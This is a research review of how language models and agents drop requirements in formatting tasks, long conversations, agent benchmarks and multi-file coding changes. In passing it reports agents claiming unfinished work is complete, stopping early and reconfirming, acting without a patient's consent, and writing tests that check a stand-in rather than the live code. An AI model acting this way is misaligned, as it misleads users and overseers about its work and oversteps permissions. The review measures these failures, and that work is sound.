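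Many of the failures weren't cases of forgetting either. Mittal read 187 responses in which the model did the extra work correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that work. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and put the summary underneath. The checker counted this as a failure because "Peace!" didn't end the whole response, but a person could easily have read the prompt the way o4-mini did. Mittal put 44 of the 187 failures in this category. In another case, o4-mini listed three dog names with bullet points, as the prompt required, then used four more list items to work through the arithmetic. In both cases, the model followed the requirement but applied it to only part of the response. Under the definitions used here, that is closer to misreading a requirement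 than to dropping it.

### What the reminder did

Mittal also tried a prompt that put the requirement at the top under a heading in capitals, followed by the extra task and a final reminder to remember all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to 90% to 100% for every model and task, and was often higher than with no extra task.

The heading and reminder may not fully explain why the result was better than the baseline, because the new prompt also left out the original writing task. The model had one thing to do instead of two, so it could no longer apply the requirement to the wrong half of its response. With a trivia question, for example, the average response fell from 558 tokens to 248. Mittal didn't test the heading, the reminder and the shorter task separately.

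A second experiment tested the reminder more fairly. Mittal combined one, two, three or five requirements with zero, one or three arithmetic problems, and ran each combination with and without the closing reminder. On average, the reminder increased the share of responses that met every requirement by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect on individual combinations ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 30, but each combination had only about ten prompts, so much of that spread could be chance. A general reminder may help a little, but it probably doesn't solve the problem. The models again followed prohibitions reliably, obeying the ban on commas every time and the ban on certain words at least 99% of the time.

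### Prohibitions in long conversations

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. The "omission constraints" in the title are prohibitions, and the "commission constraints" are things that every response must include. Gamage simulated a session in which a model helps a team debug a web application:

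1. In the second turn, the model reads a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three require it to include something and five are prohibitions.
2. The model investigates the fault with simulated tools. After the fifth turn, the user's messages mostly just tell it to continue.
3. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed written summary of the incident.
4. A program checks the summary against all eight rules.

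Gamage ran 4,416 of these sessions with 12 models, but recorded results by rule for only four of the models. The table shows compliance at turns 5 and 25 for three of them, and each figure is based on 30 sessions. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed every rule at both turns.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
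| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

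Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer but keep following required inclusions, but the table supports a narrower claim. Two models did badly on the ban on bullet points and one did badly on the ban on code blocks, but the models mostly followed the other prohibitions. Among the required inclusions, Qwen did worst on the audit marker, a terminal requirement, which it included in only a third of its summaries at turn 25.

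Longer sessions also give a model more of its own text to copy. By turn 25, it may have many examples of the right behavior, such as writing "STATUS:" at the top of each reply, or of the wrong behavior, such as using bullet points. Obeying a rule by leaving something out produces no such examples. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this copying from a weakening influence of the policy file. Replacing the earlier replies with perfect ones would help to separate them.

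Length had an effect even when the number of turns stayed the same. In some sessions, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens unrelated to the rules. At turn 5, this lowered compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. Gamage also tested neutral filler of similar length on two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The filler accounted for 38% of the effect in Gemini and none in Llama, so the content of the added text seems to matter as well as its length.

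Both studies can be right, because they tested different situations. Mittal's models wrote one response, usually of no more than about 1,000 tokens, straight after reading the requirement. Gamage's models read the rules in a file and then worked for up to 25 turns, with as much as 35,000 tokens in between. The prohibitions were different too. Avoiding a few specified words is easy, but avoiding bullet points is harder because models habitually use them in technical summaries.

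This habit of writing lists may explain more than the distinction between prohibitions and inclusions does. In Mittal's experiment, models broke a rule requiring an exact number of bullet points by adding list items to their arithmetic. In Gamage's, they broke a rule against bullet points by writing a list. The first rule is an inclusion and the second a prohibition, but models broke both through the same tendency. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that models meet many requirements by default, even without an instruction. Models probably follow a prohibition when they have no inclination to do the forbidden thing, and risk breaking it when they have to resist that inclination for a long time. Mittal and Gamage tested only formatting rules, so it is not known whether the same applies to a rule such as "change no public interface".

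### Requirements that arrive over several turns

People often add requirements as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov reviews three tests of this, including Multi-IF, a set of 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. The user adds one requirement in the second turn and another in the third, and the earlier ones stay in force. All 14 models did worse with each turn. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%, and models increasingly broke requirements they had met earlier in the same conversation. But the number of requirements also rises with each turn, so the test can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of more requirements.

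MMMT-IF measured the same problem over longer conversations. Models answered questions about images for up to 20 turns, while the user occasionally added a rule about the form of the answers, with at most six in force at once. Averaged over three models, the share of rules followed fell from 81% in the first turn to 64% in the twentieth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 100% of rules when one was in force and 74% when six were. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 68% to 40%.

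In MMMT-IF, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average, a much larger gain than Mittal's closing reminder produced when several requirements applied. Mittal's reminder only told the model to follow the instructions above, whereas this one restated them. It also helped the models find rules that were scattered over a long conversation, a problem to which the "lost in the middle" result may well apply.

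SEQUOR (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of conversation length from that of the number of requirements. It uses requirements taken from real conversations and keeps them in force for 50 turns. With a single requirement, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, which can't be due to a growing list of requirements. It fell by more than 38% with several requirements from the start, and by more than 40% when the user introduced them one after another. The last two figures are similar, which suggests that it made little difference whether the requirements arrived together or one at a time.

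The figure for a single requirement is somewhat uncertain because the language model that judged the answers wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct ones. A constant error rate would not produce a decline, but Kutomanov points out that the data can't show whether the judge made more mistakes as conversations grew longer.

SEQUOR also replaced a requirement partway through some conversations. Compliance returned to its initial level and then declined faster than before. The outdated requirement remains in the text, which may partly explain the faster decline. In a simpler test by Wang and Sun, models read a stream of updates to several values and had to report the latest value of each. The models became less accurate as the number of outdated values grew, even when the total input length stayed the same.

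### The same request in different words

The experiments so far changed the requirements or the text around them. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) changed only the phrasing. A language model rewrote requests to email assistants in ten styles, such as formal, casual, indirect or verbose, and a rule-based program produced versions in four varieties of English. Automatic checks rejected any version that changed a number or a protected detail, such as an address, or that asked for something different. Two of the researchers also reviewed 120 versions by hand and agreed completely on whether each one kept the original intent.

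Two of their three tests involved agents that use tools. ToolTalk contains 50 conversations and compares the agent's tool calls with the correct ones. The version of WorkBench they used contains 90 email tasks and counts a task as correct only if the simulated mailbox and other data end up in exactly the right state. With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 52.7% of the ToolTalk conversations and 90.7% of the WorkBench tasks.

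Formal wording lowered those rates by 13.9 and 12.2 points. Indirect wording, which hints at the request or states a need, lowered them by 22.4 and 10.7 points. Casual wording made no significant difference. Neither did most of the plain rewrites used as controls, so the losses don't seem to come from rewriting itself. One exception was a concise version of the ToolTalk requests, which lowered the rate by 9 points.

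Chen and colleagues also separated missing actions from wrong ones, which few other studies of wording do. On ToolTalk, agents using three different models made a smaller share of the required tool calls when the wording was formal or indirect. The six reductions ranged from 6.8 to 17 points, and all were statistically significant. Changes in the rate of incorrect actions ranged from -1.9 to +4.1 points, and none was significant.

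Some of the missing actions may not be dropped requirements. An agent given a hint instead of an instruction might reasonably ask what the user wants, and a score based on tool calls would still count the action as missing. This explanation is less convincing for formal wording, which Chen and colleagues defined as complete sentences with standard punctuation and no slang or contractions.

Single responses are also sensitive to wording. Dong and colleagues, also in Kutomanov's review, gave models several close variants of the same task, with the instruction paraphrased, a requirement restructured or a distraction added. They gave credit only if the model succeeded on every variant. Compared with an ordinary test, scores fell by up to 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Much of that drop could again come from multiplying the chances of success on each variant, even if no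 wording were harder than another. The email experiment avoids this problem because it compares each style with the original request separately.

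## Agent benchmarks in which the amount of work grows

Unlike a model writing a single response, an agent with tools can go back to what it skipped, but it also has to decide when the work is complete. Several benchmarks from 2026 give agents long tasks and measure how much of the work the agents do before stopping.

### Building longer tasks from the same parts

The most systematic of these benchmarks simulates seven kinds of business work, including finance, logistics, document publishing and manufacturing. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, build each task from modules. A module is a piece of work with defined inputs, defined outputs and a test of whether it is complete. Software creates the tasks in four steps:

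1. A program chooses modules and gives them specific objects to work on, such as pages to publish or bookings to arrange.
2. It links the modules, so that one may need the output of the module before it, of several modules at once, or of one from much earlier in the task.
3. It sets limits on shared resources and, in some tasks, schedules a change partway through, such as a corrected source, that makes finished work out of date.
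4. A second program, which follows fixed rules, completes the task with the tools the agents will have. This proves that the task is possible.

The last step also measures the workload, which is the total number of tokens in the second program's tool calls and their results. This figure depends only on the task, so an agent's unnecessary steps don't increase it. The tasks fall into five bands, from 64K (up to about 65,000 tokens) to 1M (about 520,000 to 1,050,000 tokens). A document task has 6 to 10 pages in the smallest band and 52 to 105 in the largest.

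Liu and colleagues gave five models the same 1,050 tasks, 210 in each band, and scored the results in two ways. One score is the share of "local goals" met, such as published pages or accepted bookings, and is close to a requirement-level rate. The other is the share of tasks in which the agent met every local goal and every condition on the final delivery, and is close to an all-met rate.

| Model | Local goals met, 64K | Local goals met, 1M | Tasks completed, 64K | Tasks completed, 1M |
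|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |

Averaged over the five models, the share of local goals met fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. Some goals depend on earlier ones, so the fall could reflect early failures that block later goals. If the goals were independent, adding more of them would not by itself lower the share met. Suppose each goal needs the one before it, and an agent that reaches a goal has a 98% chance of meeting it. On average, the agent would meet 90% of the goals in a chain of ten and 49% in a chain of eighty, even though its chance of meeting each goal it reaches stays the same. This is only an illustration, since the real tasks are not simple chains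 and agents can retry after a failure. But it shows that a falling requirement-level rate is weaker evidence of neglect in linked tasks than in a list of unrelated requirements.

### Stopping early or running out of budget

An agent that meets few goals may have used up its tool calls or stopped with plenty left, and its score is the same either way. To tell these cases apart, Liu and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent submitted a final answer and failed the task. They counted those in which the agent had met less than 25% of the local goals and had more than 50% of its tool calls unused.

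| Workload | Local goals met, all runs | Failed final answers with both measurements | Little done, most calls unused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 90.4% | 206 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 128K | 80.0% | 406 | 21 | 5.2% |
| 256K | 71.0% | 518 | 79 | 15.3% |
| 512K | 57.5% | 609 | 191 | 31.4% |
| 1M | 46.8% | 706 | 381 | 54.0% |

Across all bands, only 169 of the 2,826 failed runs ended because the agent had used its whole allowance of calls. Longer tasks didn't have tighter limits, because the allowance grew with the task. It was the number of calls in the reference run plus half of those that carried out business work, so at most one and a half times the reference run. An agent that stopped with more than half its allowance left had therefore made less than three quarters of the calls that the reference program needed. These stops were not accidental, since the software asked every agent to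 confirm before it accepted a final answer.

In one document task from the largest band, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 pages, using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. It submitted a final answer, was asked whether it was sure, and submitted again without doing any more work.

The rise from 2.4% to 54.0% doesn't by itself mean that long tasks make agents give up sooner. An agent that always stopped after a similar amount of work would also show a steep rise, since eleven pages would have been enough to finish any document task in the smallest band. On average, agents completed more goals in the largest band than in the smallest in six of the seven kinds of work. Gemini's logistics results are harder to explain this way, because it completed about 15 of 16 bookings in the smallest band but only about one of 224 to 320 in the largest.

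The 54.0% is a share of failed final answers, not a rate of dropped requirements. Early stops of this kind make up 36.3% of all runs in the largest band. The count includes both agents that claimed to be finished and agents that accurately said what was unfinished and why they were stopping, which the instructions allowed.

### One model, two scaffolds

Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped earliest. In the largest band, it submitted 83.0% of its failed final answers after doing little of the work and with most of its calls unused, and its median failed run had 96.1% of its allowance left. The share of such early answers was 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 335 measured failed final answers from the other three models combined in that band, 137 (41%) were also early in this sense, so early stopping was common even without the two models that Liu and colleagues single out.

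Agents don't always drop requirements in long tasks. Grok 4.6 completed every document task, including those with around 100 pages. In one logistics task, it arranged all 256 bookings over 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which returned errors.

When a model stops also depends on the scaffold. Liu and colleagues reran 50 of the finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, keeping the same reasoning effort and tool allowances. The model completed 84% of them, compared with 18% in the benchmark's own scaffold, and its failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. Codex also differed in its tool interface, its method of shortening old text and its provider route, so the cause of the improvement can't be isolated. A low score on a benchmark like this one can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

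Lost text seems to explain only part of the failures. Agents passed a step on the first attempt 77.2% of the time when the scaffold's summary of older text had left out an earlier result the step needed, compared with 84.5% when the full result was still in context. After further attempts, the gap narrowed, with pass rates of 89.8% and 91.8%, probably because agents could look the result up again. The missing text contained results, not instructions, and an agent may have less reason to look up an instruction it no longer knows about.

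### What else grows with the number of requirements

In the document tasks, the number of pages rises about tenfold from the smallest band to the largest, but the chains linking them also deepen, from 2–4 levels to 18–35. More pages also need more tool calls, which lengthen the text the model works from. The decline could come from any of these changes, and the published results don't separate them. The benchmark's generators have separate settings for size, links and updates, so a future experiment could add independent pages without deepening the chain.

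The kind of work also matters greatly. In the largest band, Grok met 100% of the local goals in document tasks, where publishing a page follows much the same procedure each time. It met 22.3% in research tasks, where it had to combine evidence over several rounds and revise its reading when a source changed. Repeating a procedure a hundred times was evidently easier for Grok than keeping track of growing evidence over six rounds.

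Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways to lengthen a task. Depth extension inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before a file change. Breadth extension combines several separate tasks into one request, which is closer to adding items to a list. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in four settings, and in each, success fell sharply once a task had more than a certain number of subtasks. Because they recommend depth for operating-system and database tasks and breadth for web and robot tasks, comparing the two methods would also mean comparing different kinds of work.

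They sort failures into seven categories:

- *Environment*: the agent misses a change or an error signal.
- *Instruction*: the request is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it.
- *False assumption*: the agent acts on something it never checked.
- *Planning error*: the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- *Catastrophic forgetting*: an earlier instruction is still in the text but no longer affects what the agent does.
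- *Accumulated errors*: the agent builds on an earlier mistake.
- *Memory limitation*: the agent no longer has information it needs.

Partly understood instructions can look like dropped requirements. For example, a user asks an agent to change the permissions on a set of files, "except those of mine", and the agent changes all of them. But the category of partly understood instructions also includes failures caused by an unclear request, such as when an agent is asked to list "churned users" and nobody has defined the term. The category's share of failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents drop requirements.

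Wang and colleagues also found the category in short tasks, though greater length often makes it worse. By contrast, they consider forgetting, accumulated errors and memory limits mainly problems of long tasks. One run can have several labels, and a language model assigned most of them. On 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed well with one person's (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

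### Repeated items and the steps around them

Many office tasks repeat the same job for each file in a folder. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such tasks in *OS-Marathon*, including expense reports, exam grading and insurance claims. Each has some preparation, a series of similar items to process, and closing steps such as filling in a summary or sending an email. A person needs roughly 50 to 200 steps to complete one.

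The best agent, GPT-5.4 with built-in computer use, filled in 68.3% of fields correctly and processed 51.4% of items without an error, but completed only 11.5% of tasks. The reported task completion rate for people is 82.6%, but "about 80%" is a safer reading because they processed only 80.5% of items correctly, and the task rate can't exceed the item rate if both scores use the same rules and weights.

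GPT-5.4's accuracy on individual items fell slightly with task length, from 54.9% in tasks that take a person up to 100 steps to 47.9% in longer ones. The share of tasks it completed fell by more than half, from 16.2% to 6.8%, as expected when every item has to be right.

Wu and colleagues describe two failures that fit the problem of dropped requirements, but they don't report how often either occurs. First, agents often stop before they have processed every item. In an insurance claim with five supporting files, GPT-5.4 entered only two before starting the email to the insurer. It attached nothing to the email, typed the subject into the address field and never sent it. Second, agents tend to pick the next item as they go instead of working through the folder in order, which makes it hard to notice what is left. A message such as "Invoice submitted successfully" can add to the problem if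 the agent takes it to mean that the whole report is finished.

The other failure is skipping steps that don't belong to any one item, such as a summary of expenses by category. This happens especially when the form requires the step but the user never mentioned it. In that case, the skipped step isn't strictly a dropped requirement, because the instruction didn't state it.

Tasks in *SkillHorizon* also have conditions on the final delivery, and only 11 of its 5,250 runs met every local goal and then failed the task. Agents may therefore be less likely to fail the closing step when the task states it, although this count includes only runs that had already succeeded at everything else.

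Wu and colleagues tried using an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and gives each part to a fresh agent. Handing out the items one at a time should help if the main problem is stopping partway through the folder. The share of items processed correctly fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one run, an agent wrongly removed the uploaded receipts, and the next one continued from the damaged form without knowing what had happened. A recording of a person doing a few of the items, which the agent could consult at each step, raised the share to 41.2%. For this agent, at least, doing each item correctly was a bigger problem than remembering to continue.

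### When the final report claims success

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measures how often an agent's final message claims that unfinished work is complete, which none of the results so far show. It uses simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. The agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription, ask for the patient's consent and place the order. Vasudevan and colleagues built 47 cases from real ones and ran each of 14 models three times on every case.

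Agents failed to reach all the required outcomes in 1,053 of the 1,974 runs. In 744 of these they ended the case themselves, and in 219 they reached the limit of 150 actions. Only 3% of the early endings came before the agent had carried out any operation.

Two reviewers, who didn't know the model or the score, then labelled the final summary of each run. They judged that 717 summaries clearly claimed completion, and 233 of these (32%) came from runs that lacked at least one required outcome. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agreement between the first two reviewers was moderate (0.48 on the scale used above), and other reviewers settled the disagreements.

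The 32% is a share of claims. The same 233 summaries make up about 12% of all runs and 22% of the incomplete ones, so most agents that fell short did not flatly claim success. About a third of all the summaries described both finished and open work. The opening brief didn't list the required outcomes, so agents had to discover much of what a case required, and some of the missing outcomes were things the agent never learned it had to do.

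Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to find the steps that lead to the outcome. When they gave two models a sequence of steps known to work, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Across the cases, the length of that sequence also predicted failure better than a difficulty score based on delays, hidden contacts and permissions.

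This is good evidence that the two models can follow a long list of explicit steps. It is much weaker evidence about forgetting, because after every action the software rebuilt a file of all the facts, sources, contacts and results so far and showed it to the model. Vasudevan and colleagues say that this design tests planning rather than memory. An agent without such a file could forget far more.

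The benchmark also sets rules for how the agent reaches the outcomes, and agents often broke them. Of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, 254 broke a rule, most often by acting without a permission such as the patient's consent. Agents read the guide to consent in 76% of runs, but still acted without a needed permission in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which they hadn't read it. Among the runs that reached every outcome, the first such violation came at a median of 42% of the way through. When a model missed a permission in a case, it usually did so in at least two of its three attempts. In seven of the hardest cases, almost every agent missed the same permission. Whether an agent misses a permission thus seems to depend heavily on which permission it is, and hardly at all on how near the end of the work it comes.

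### The same requirements, all at once or in stages

Software developers often add requirements after seeing a first version. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this by keeping the final list of requirements fixed and changing when the agent receives them. Its 61 tasks have two to eight stages. In one task, a user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape.

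Twelve models attempted each task under three conditions. They completed 40.3% of tasks when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, completed 59.0%, 68.9%, and 72.1%, respectively.

This result is the clearest sign in these benchmarks that the number of requirements an agent faces at once matters, because the finished program had to pass the same tests whether the requirements came all at once or in stages. It isn't conclusive, because an agent that received its requirements in stages also had several working sessions instead of one, and the extra time alone could have helped.

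Older requirements caused the agent more trouble than new requests. When a stage introduced information the agent couldn't have had earlier, the agent implemented the new behaviour on its first response in 77.3% of cases. After the agent successfully repaired one reported failure, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Of the requirements that had already passed and were tested again, 11.4% failed a later check.

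Those two percentages include both dropped requirements and other failures. Sometimes the agent had never finished the other requirement, and sometimes its latest edit broke something that used to work. A user who opens the program can't tell which happened. If the agent ticks each item on a requirement checklist once and never rechecks it, the checklist would help only with unfinished requirements.

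Feng and colleagues also inspected every failed run. In 75.3% of them, the agent either had not tested the feature the way a user would reach it or had tested a stand-in, such as an internal helper function. One agent wrote a new routine for merging data and a test that the routine passed, but the live program still used the old routine. The agent found nothing wrong because its test did not check whether the live program used the new one.

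## Coding agents that change one place when several need changing

One request to a coding agent often calls for edits in several places. If the agent renames a function, every call to it needs the new name. A program that reads both CSV and JSON files usually has separate code for each format, so support for a new field has to go into both. Some projects generate files from other files, and an edit to the original has no effect until someone reruns the generator. Tests, configuration files and manuals may also depend on the old behavior.

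Some missed changes show up immediately. A Java program that still calls a function by its old name will not compile. Python reports the error only when that line runs, and an outdated manual never causes an error.

### Comparing an agent's patch with the developers'

Researchers usually look for partial changes by comparing the agent's patch, meaning the set of edits it made, with the reference patch. They treat the files in the reference patch as the required ones:

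file coverage = required files the agent edited ÷ required files

In the earlier example of the data-import program, suppose the reference patch changes six files: the one that defines the function, the three that call it, the tests and the manual. The agent edited the definition, two of the callers and the tests, so its file coverage is 4/6, or 67%.

A file may need several separate edits, called hunks, and the same ratio can be calculated for them. If the six files need twelve edits and the agent makes seven, its edit coverage is 58%. The two measures can differ a lot. If a fix needs 20 edits in a single file, an agent that makes one of them has 100% file coverage but 5% edit coverage.

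Both measures can also count a good solution as incomplete. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding et al., 2025) describes a bug, Codec_13, that could crash a Java program when it compared two values and one was missing. The developers deleted one file, added a safe comparison function to another, and called that function from the file with the bug. The agent Claude Code edited only the file with the bug, adding a check for missing values. Both patches fix the bug and pass all the tests, but Claude Code's file coverage is 1/3.

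Low coverage is also not by itself a rate of dropped requirements, because neither measure considers what the agent told the user.

### Large refactorings

In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, 86% of the reference patches change a single file, so an agent can do well without looking for a second one. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 170 tasks that need much broader changes. All are refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does, and the reference patches change 11.5 source files on average. In one task, 244 files of NASA's flight software have to switch from an old shared header file to a new one. Experts rewrote every task description to fully specify the change.

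GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks, 41.2%, using a scaffold called OpenHands. To see where agents fell short, Shi and colleagues compared the number of files changed in the reference patches with the number changed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The distributions match closely up to about five files and then diverge. About 90% of the reference patches change no more than 20 files, while about 90% of the agents' patches change no more than 10.

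Agents seem to miss a larger share of the files when a change involves more of them. If they had a fixed chance of missing each file, small and large changes would fall short by the same proportion, but the gap is mostly in the large ones. This evidence is indirect because it compares the number of files changed without checking which files they were. An agent that skipped a caller and added its own test file would still have the right total, so some gaps in the small changes may be hidden.

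Shi and colleagues report that the agents often edited the core files correctly but did not update more distant callers, documentation, configuration files and test data. They call this incomplete refactoring and consider it the main way agents fail.

Failed attempts took more rounds than successful ones, so the agents didn't usually fail by giving up quickly. Often an agent kept editing, failing a test and undoing the edit without reaching new files. Harder tasks would also produce this pattern, since agents take longer on them and fail more often. The number of steps also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.2 averaged 25 steps and solved 21.8% of tasks in a minimal scaffold, compared with 115 steps and 41.2% in OpenHands, which has richer tools. But Gemini 3 Pro did worse in OpenHands, so richer tools don't always help.

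### Bugs that need several edits

Nashid and colleagues tested four agents on 404 bugs whose reference patches contain at least two separate edits. For 266 of them, all the edits are in one file. The table shows how often each agent edited every file in the reference patch and how often it fixed the bug (all tests passed).

| Agent and model | Edited every required file | Fixed the bug | Fixed, edits in one file | Fixed, edits in several files |
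|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 75% | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 43% | 50% | 30% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-coder-flash | 40% | 27% | 30% | 20% |

Claude Code fixed 375 bugs but edited every required file in only 267 cases, so at least 108 of its fixes (29%) left out a file that the developers had changed. Codec_13 is evidently not a rare exception, and file coverage is a poor guide to whether a strong agent's bug fix is complete.

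Nashid and colleagues conclude that accuracy consistently declines as edits become more scattered. Between single-file and multi-file bugs, accuracy fell for the two weaker agents, but Claude Code's fell by only six points and Codex's rose slightly. Claude Code and Codex both did worst on the most scattered bugs, but there were only 15 of these, and Claude Code failed on two and Codex on four.

These results look much better than those for refactoring, partly because the bugs are smaller, with about four edits on average. The agents also had tests that failed because of the bug, and they could run them after every change. If an agent fixed one of three places and a test still failed, the failure showed that the fix was incomplete. This is consistent with the idea that agents repair omissions a test can reveal, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

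Editing every required file doesn't guarantee a fix either. Astropy-8707, a bug in a Python astronomy library, needs six edits across several files of one package. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI edited every required file, but none of them fixed the bug, and neither did Qwen Code. Checking which files an agent edited doesn't show whether it missed one of the six edits or made all six and got one wrong.

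Twelve of the 404 bugs were not fixed by any agent. For seven of the twelve, at least one agent had edited every required file. The number of edits needed doesn't seem to explain why these bugs were hard. The twelve needed 5.7 edits on average, compared with 3.8 for all 404, but a single bug with 26 edits accounts for the entire difference, and the other eleven also average 3.8.

Failed attempts in *OmniCode*, a benchmark by Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), are a closer match for the idea of changing one place when several need changing. They had several small models try to fix real bugs and kept the plausible patches that failed. They describe the size of a patch with this score:

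complexity = files + separate edits + lines changed ÷ 10

Counting lines, files and separate edits together, the correct Java patches average 19.2 and the failed ones 3.1. Much of that difference is in the number of lines. Subtracting the published line averages leaves about 9.7 for the correct patches and 2.3 for the failed ones. A patch with one edit in one file scores 2, the minimum, and each further edit adds at least 1, so at least about 70% of the failed patches must have changed a single place. Some may have changed the wrong place, and the two averages don't cover exactly the same bugs. The models, such as Llama 3 8B, are also far weaker than those people use as coding agents today.

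### Places the agent never opened

An agent may leave a place unchanged because it never found it, or because it saw the code and didn't change it. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recorded which files agents opened and which they changed, so its results help distinguish these two cases. Its 100 tasks are based on proposals for new features in large software projects such as the Python language and Kubernetes. A proposal is about 5,000 words long and describes what the feature should do. The project has 2.4 million lines of code on average, and the developers' change affects 65 files.

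Peng and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and scaffold, and the best one solved 14% of the tasks. Individual parts of a proposal were also difficult to complete. Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, completing 26.3% of the parts that require code.

The table shows the range across agents for files and functions that already existed before the change.

| Share of the places changed by the developers | Agent opened them | Agent changed them |
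|---|---|---|
| Files | 46–86% | 37–65% |
| Functions | 32–83% | 21–53% |

Both explanations have some support. The agent that opened the most required files still missed 14% of them, and the one that opened the fewest missed more than half. But no agent is reported to have changed more than 65% of the required files, so the agent that opened 86% must have opened at least 21% without changing them. It may not have identified them as relevant, or it may have considered a change and dropped it. Some of the unchanged files probably didn't need changing in the agent's own design, as in Codec_13.

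Peng and colleagues also sorted the causes of failure, counting each failed run as one unit divided among all the problems they detected in it. Agents had an average of about 93 failed runs that could be analyzed, and 30.0 of those units went to "missing cross-module context", by far the largest part of the failures to locate the right code. Overlooked constraints in the proposal accounted for only about 0.8 units. Agents therefore seem to understand the request but not find all the code it affects.

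The comparison is uneven, however. A fixed rule assigns the cross-module label when an agent changed only some of the reference files, so the label shows that the change was partial but not why. A language model looked for overlooked constraints without seeing the reference patch and was told to report a problem only if it could cite specific steps, so it was bound to find fewer of them.

Another label, for required code that the agent read but didn't change, averaged about 9 units. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it received 20.5 units in the scaffold Pi but only 0.7 in Codex. Nashid and colleagues found that Codex does all its reading through shell commands, which may make it harder for a rule to detect that Codex has read a file. The true split between code that agents never read and code they read but didn't change is therefore uncertain.

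Peng and colleagues added to each proposal a list of files and a description of the program's interfaces, both taken from the reference solution. Opus 5 in Claude Code then solved 34% of the tasks, up from 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex went from 3% to 25%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode from 1% to 17%. These gains are better evidence than the labels are that agents have trouble working out where a change belongs. But the additions also showed the agents what the new functions should look like, so knowing the locations can't explain all of the improvement. Even with this help, the best agent failed to solve about two thirds of the tasks.

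Nashid and colleagues gave two agents a tool for searching code by its structure and tested them on 82 bugs. With the tool, Gemini CLI edited every required file for 48 bugs instead of 42, and fixed 47 bugs instead of 39. Qwen Code hardly improved, editing every required file for 35 bugs instead of 34 and fixing 26 instead of 24. Better search seems to help some agents, but the gains are small enough that chance could explain part of them.

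### Named and implied places

Whether a missed place counts as a dropped requirement depends on the instruction. In the data-import example, the developer asked the agent to update the callers "in the three files that use it". The forgotten script was one of those files, so the agent dropped part of a stated requirement. If the developer had asked the agent only to rename the function, the script would still have stopped working, but the agent would have completed one requirement partially, not dropped a separate one.

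Most of the missed places in these studies are implied by the task description but not named in it. The proposals that Peng and colleagues used mention only 7.3% of the classes, or units of code, that the reference patches change. An agent has to find the rest by reading the project. The refactoring tasks fall between named and implied, since a short description can cover hundreds of files with one general rule.

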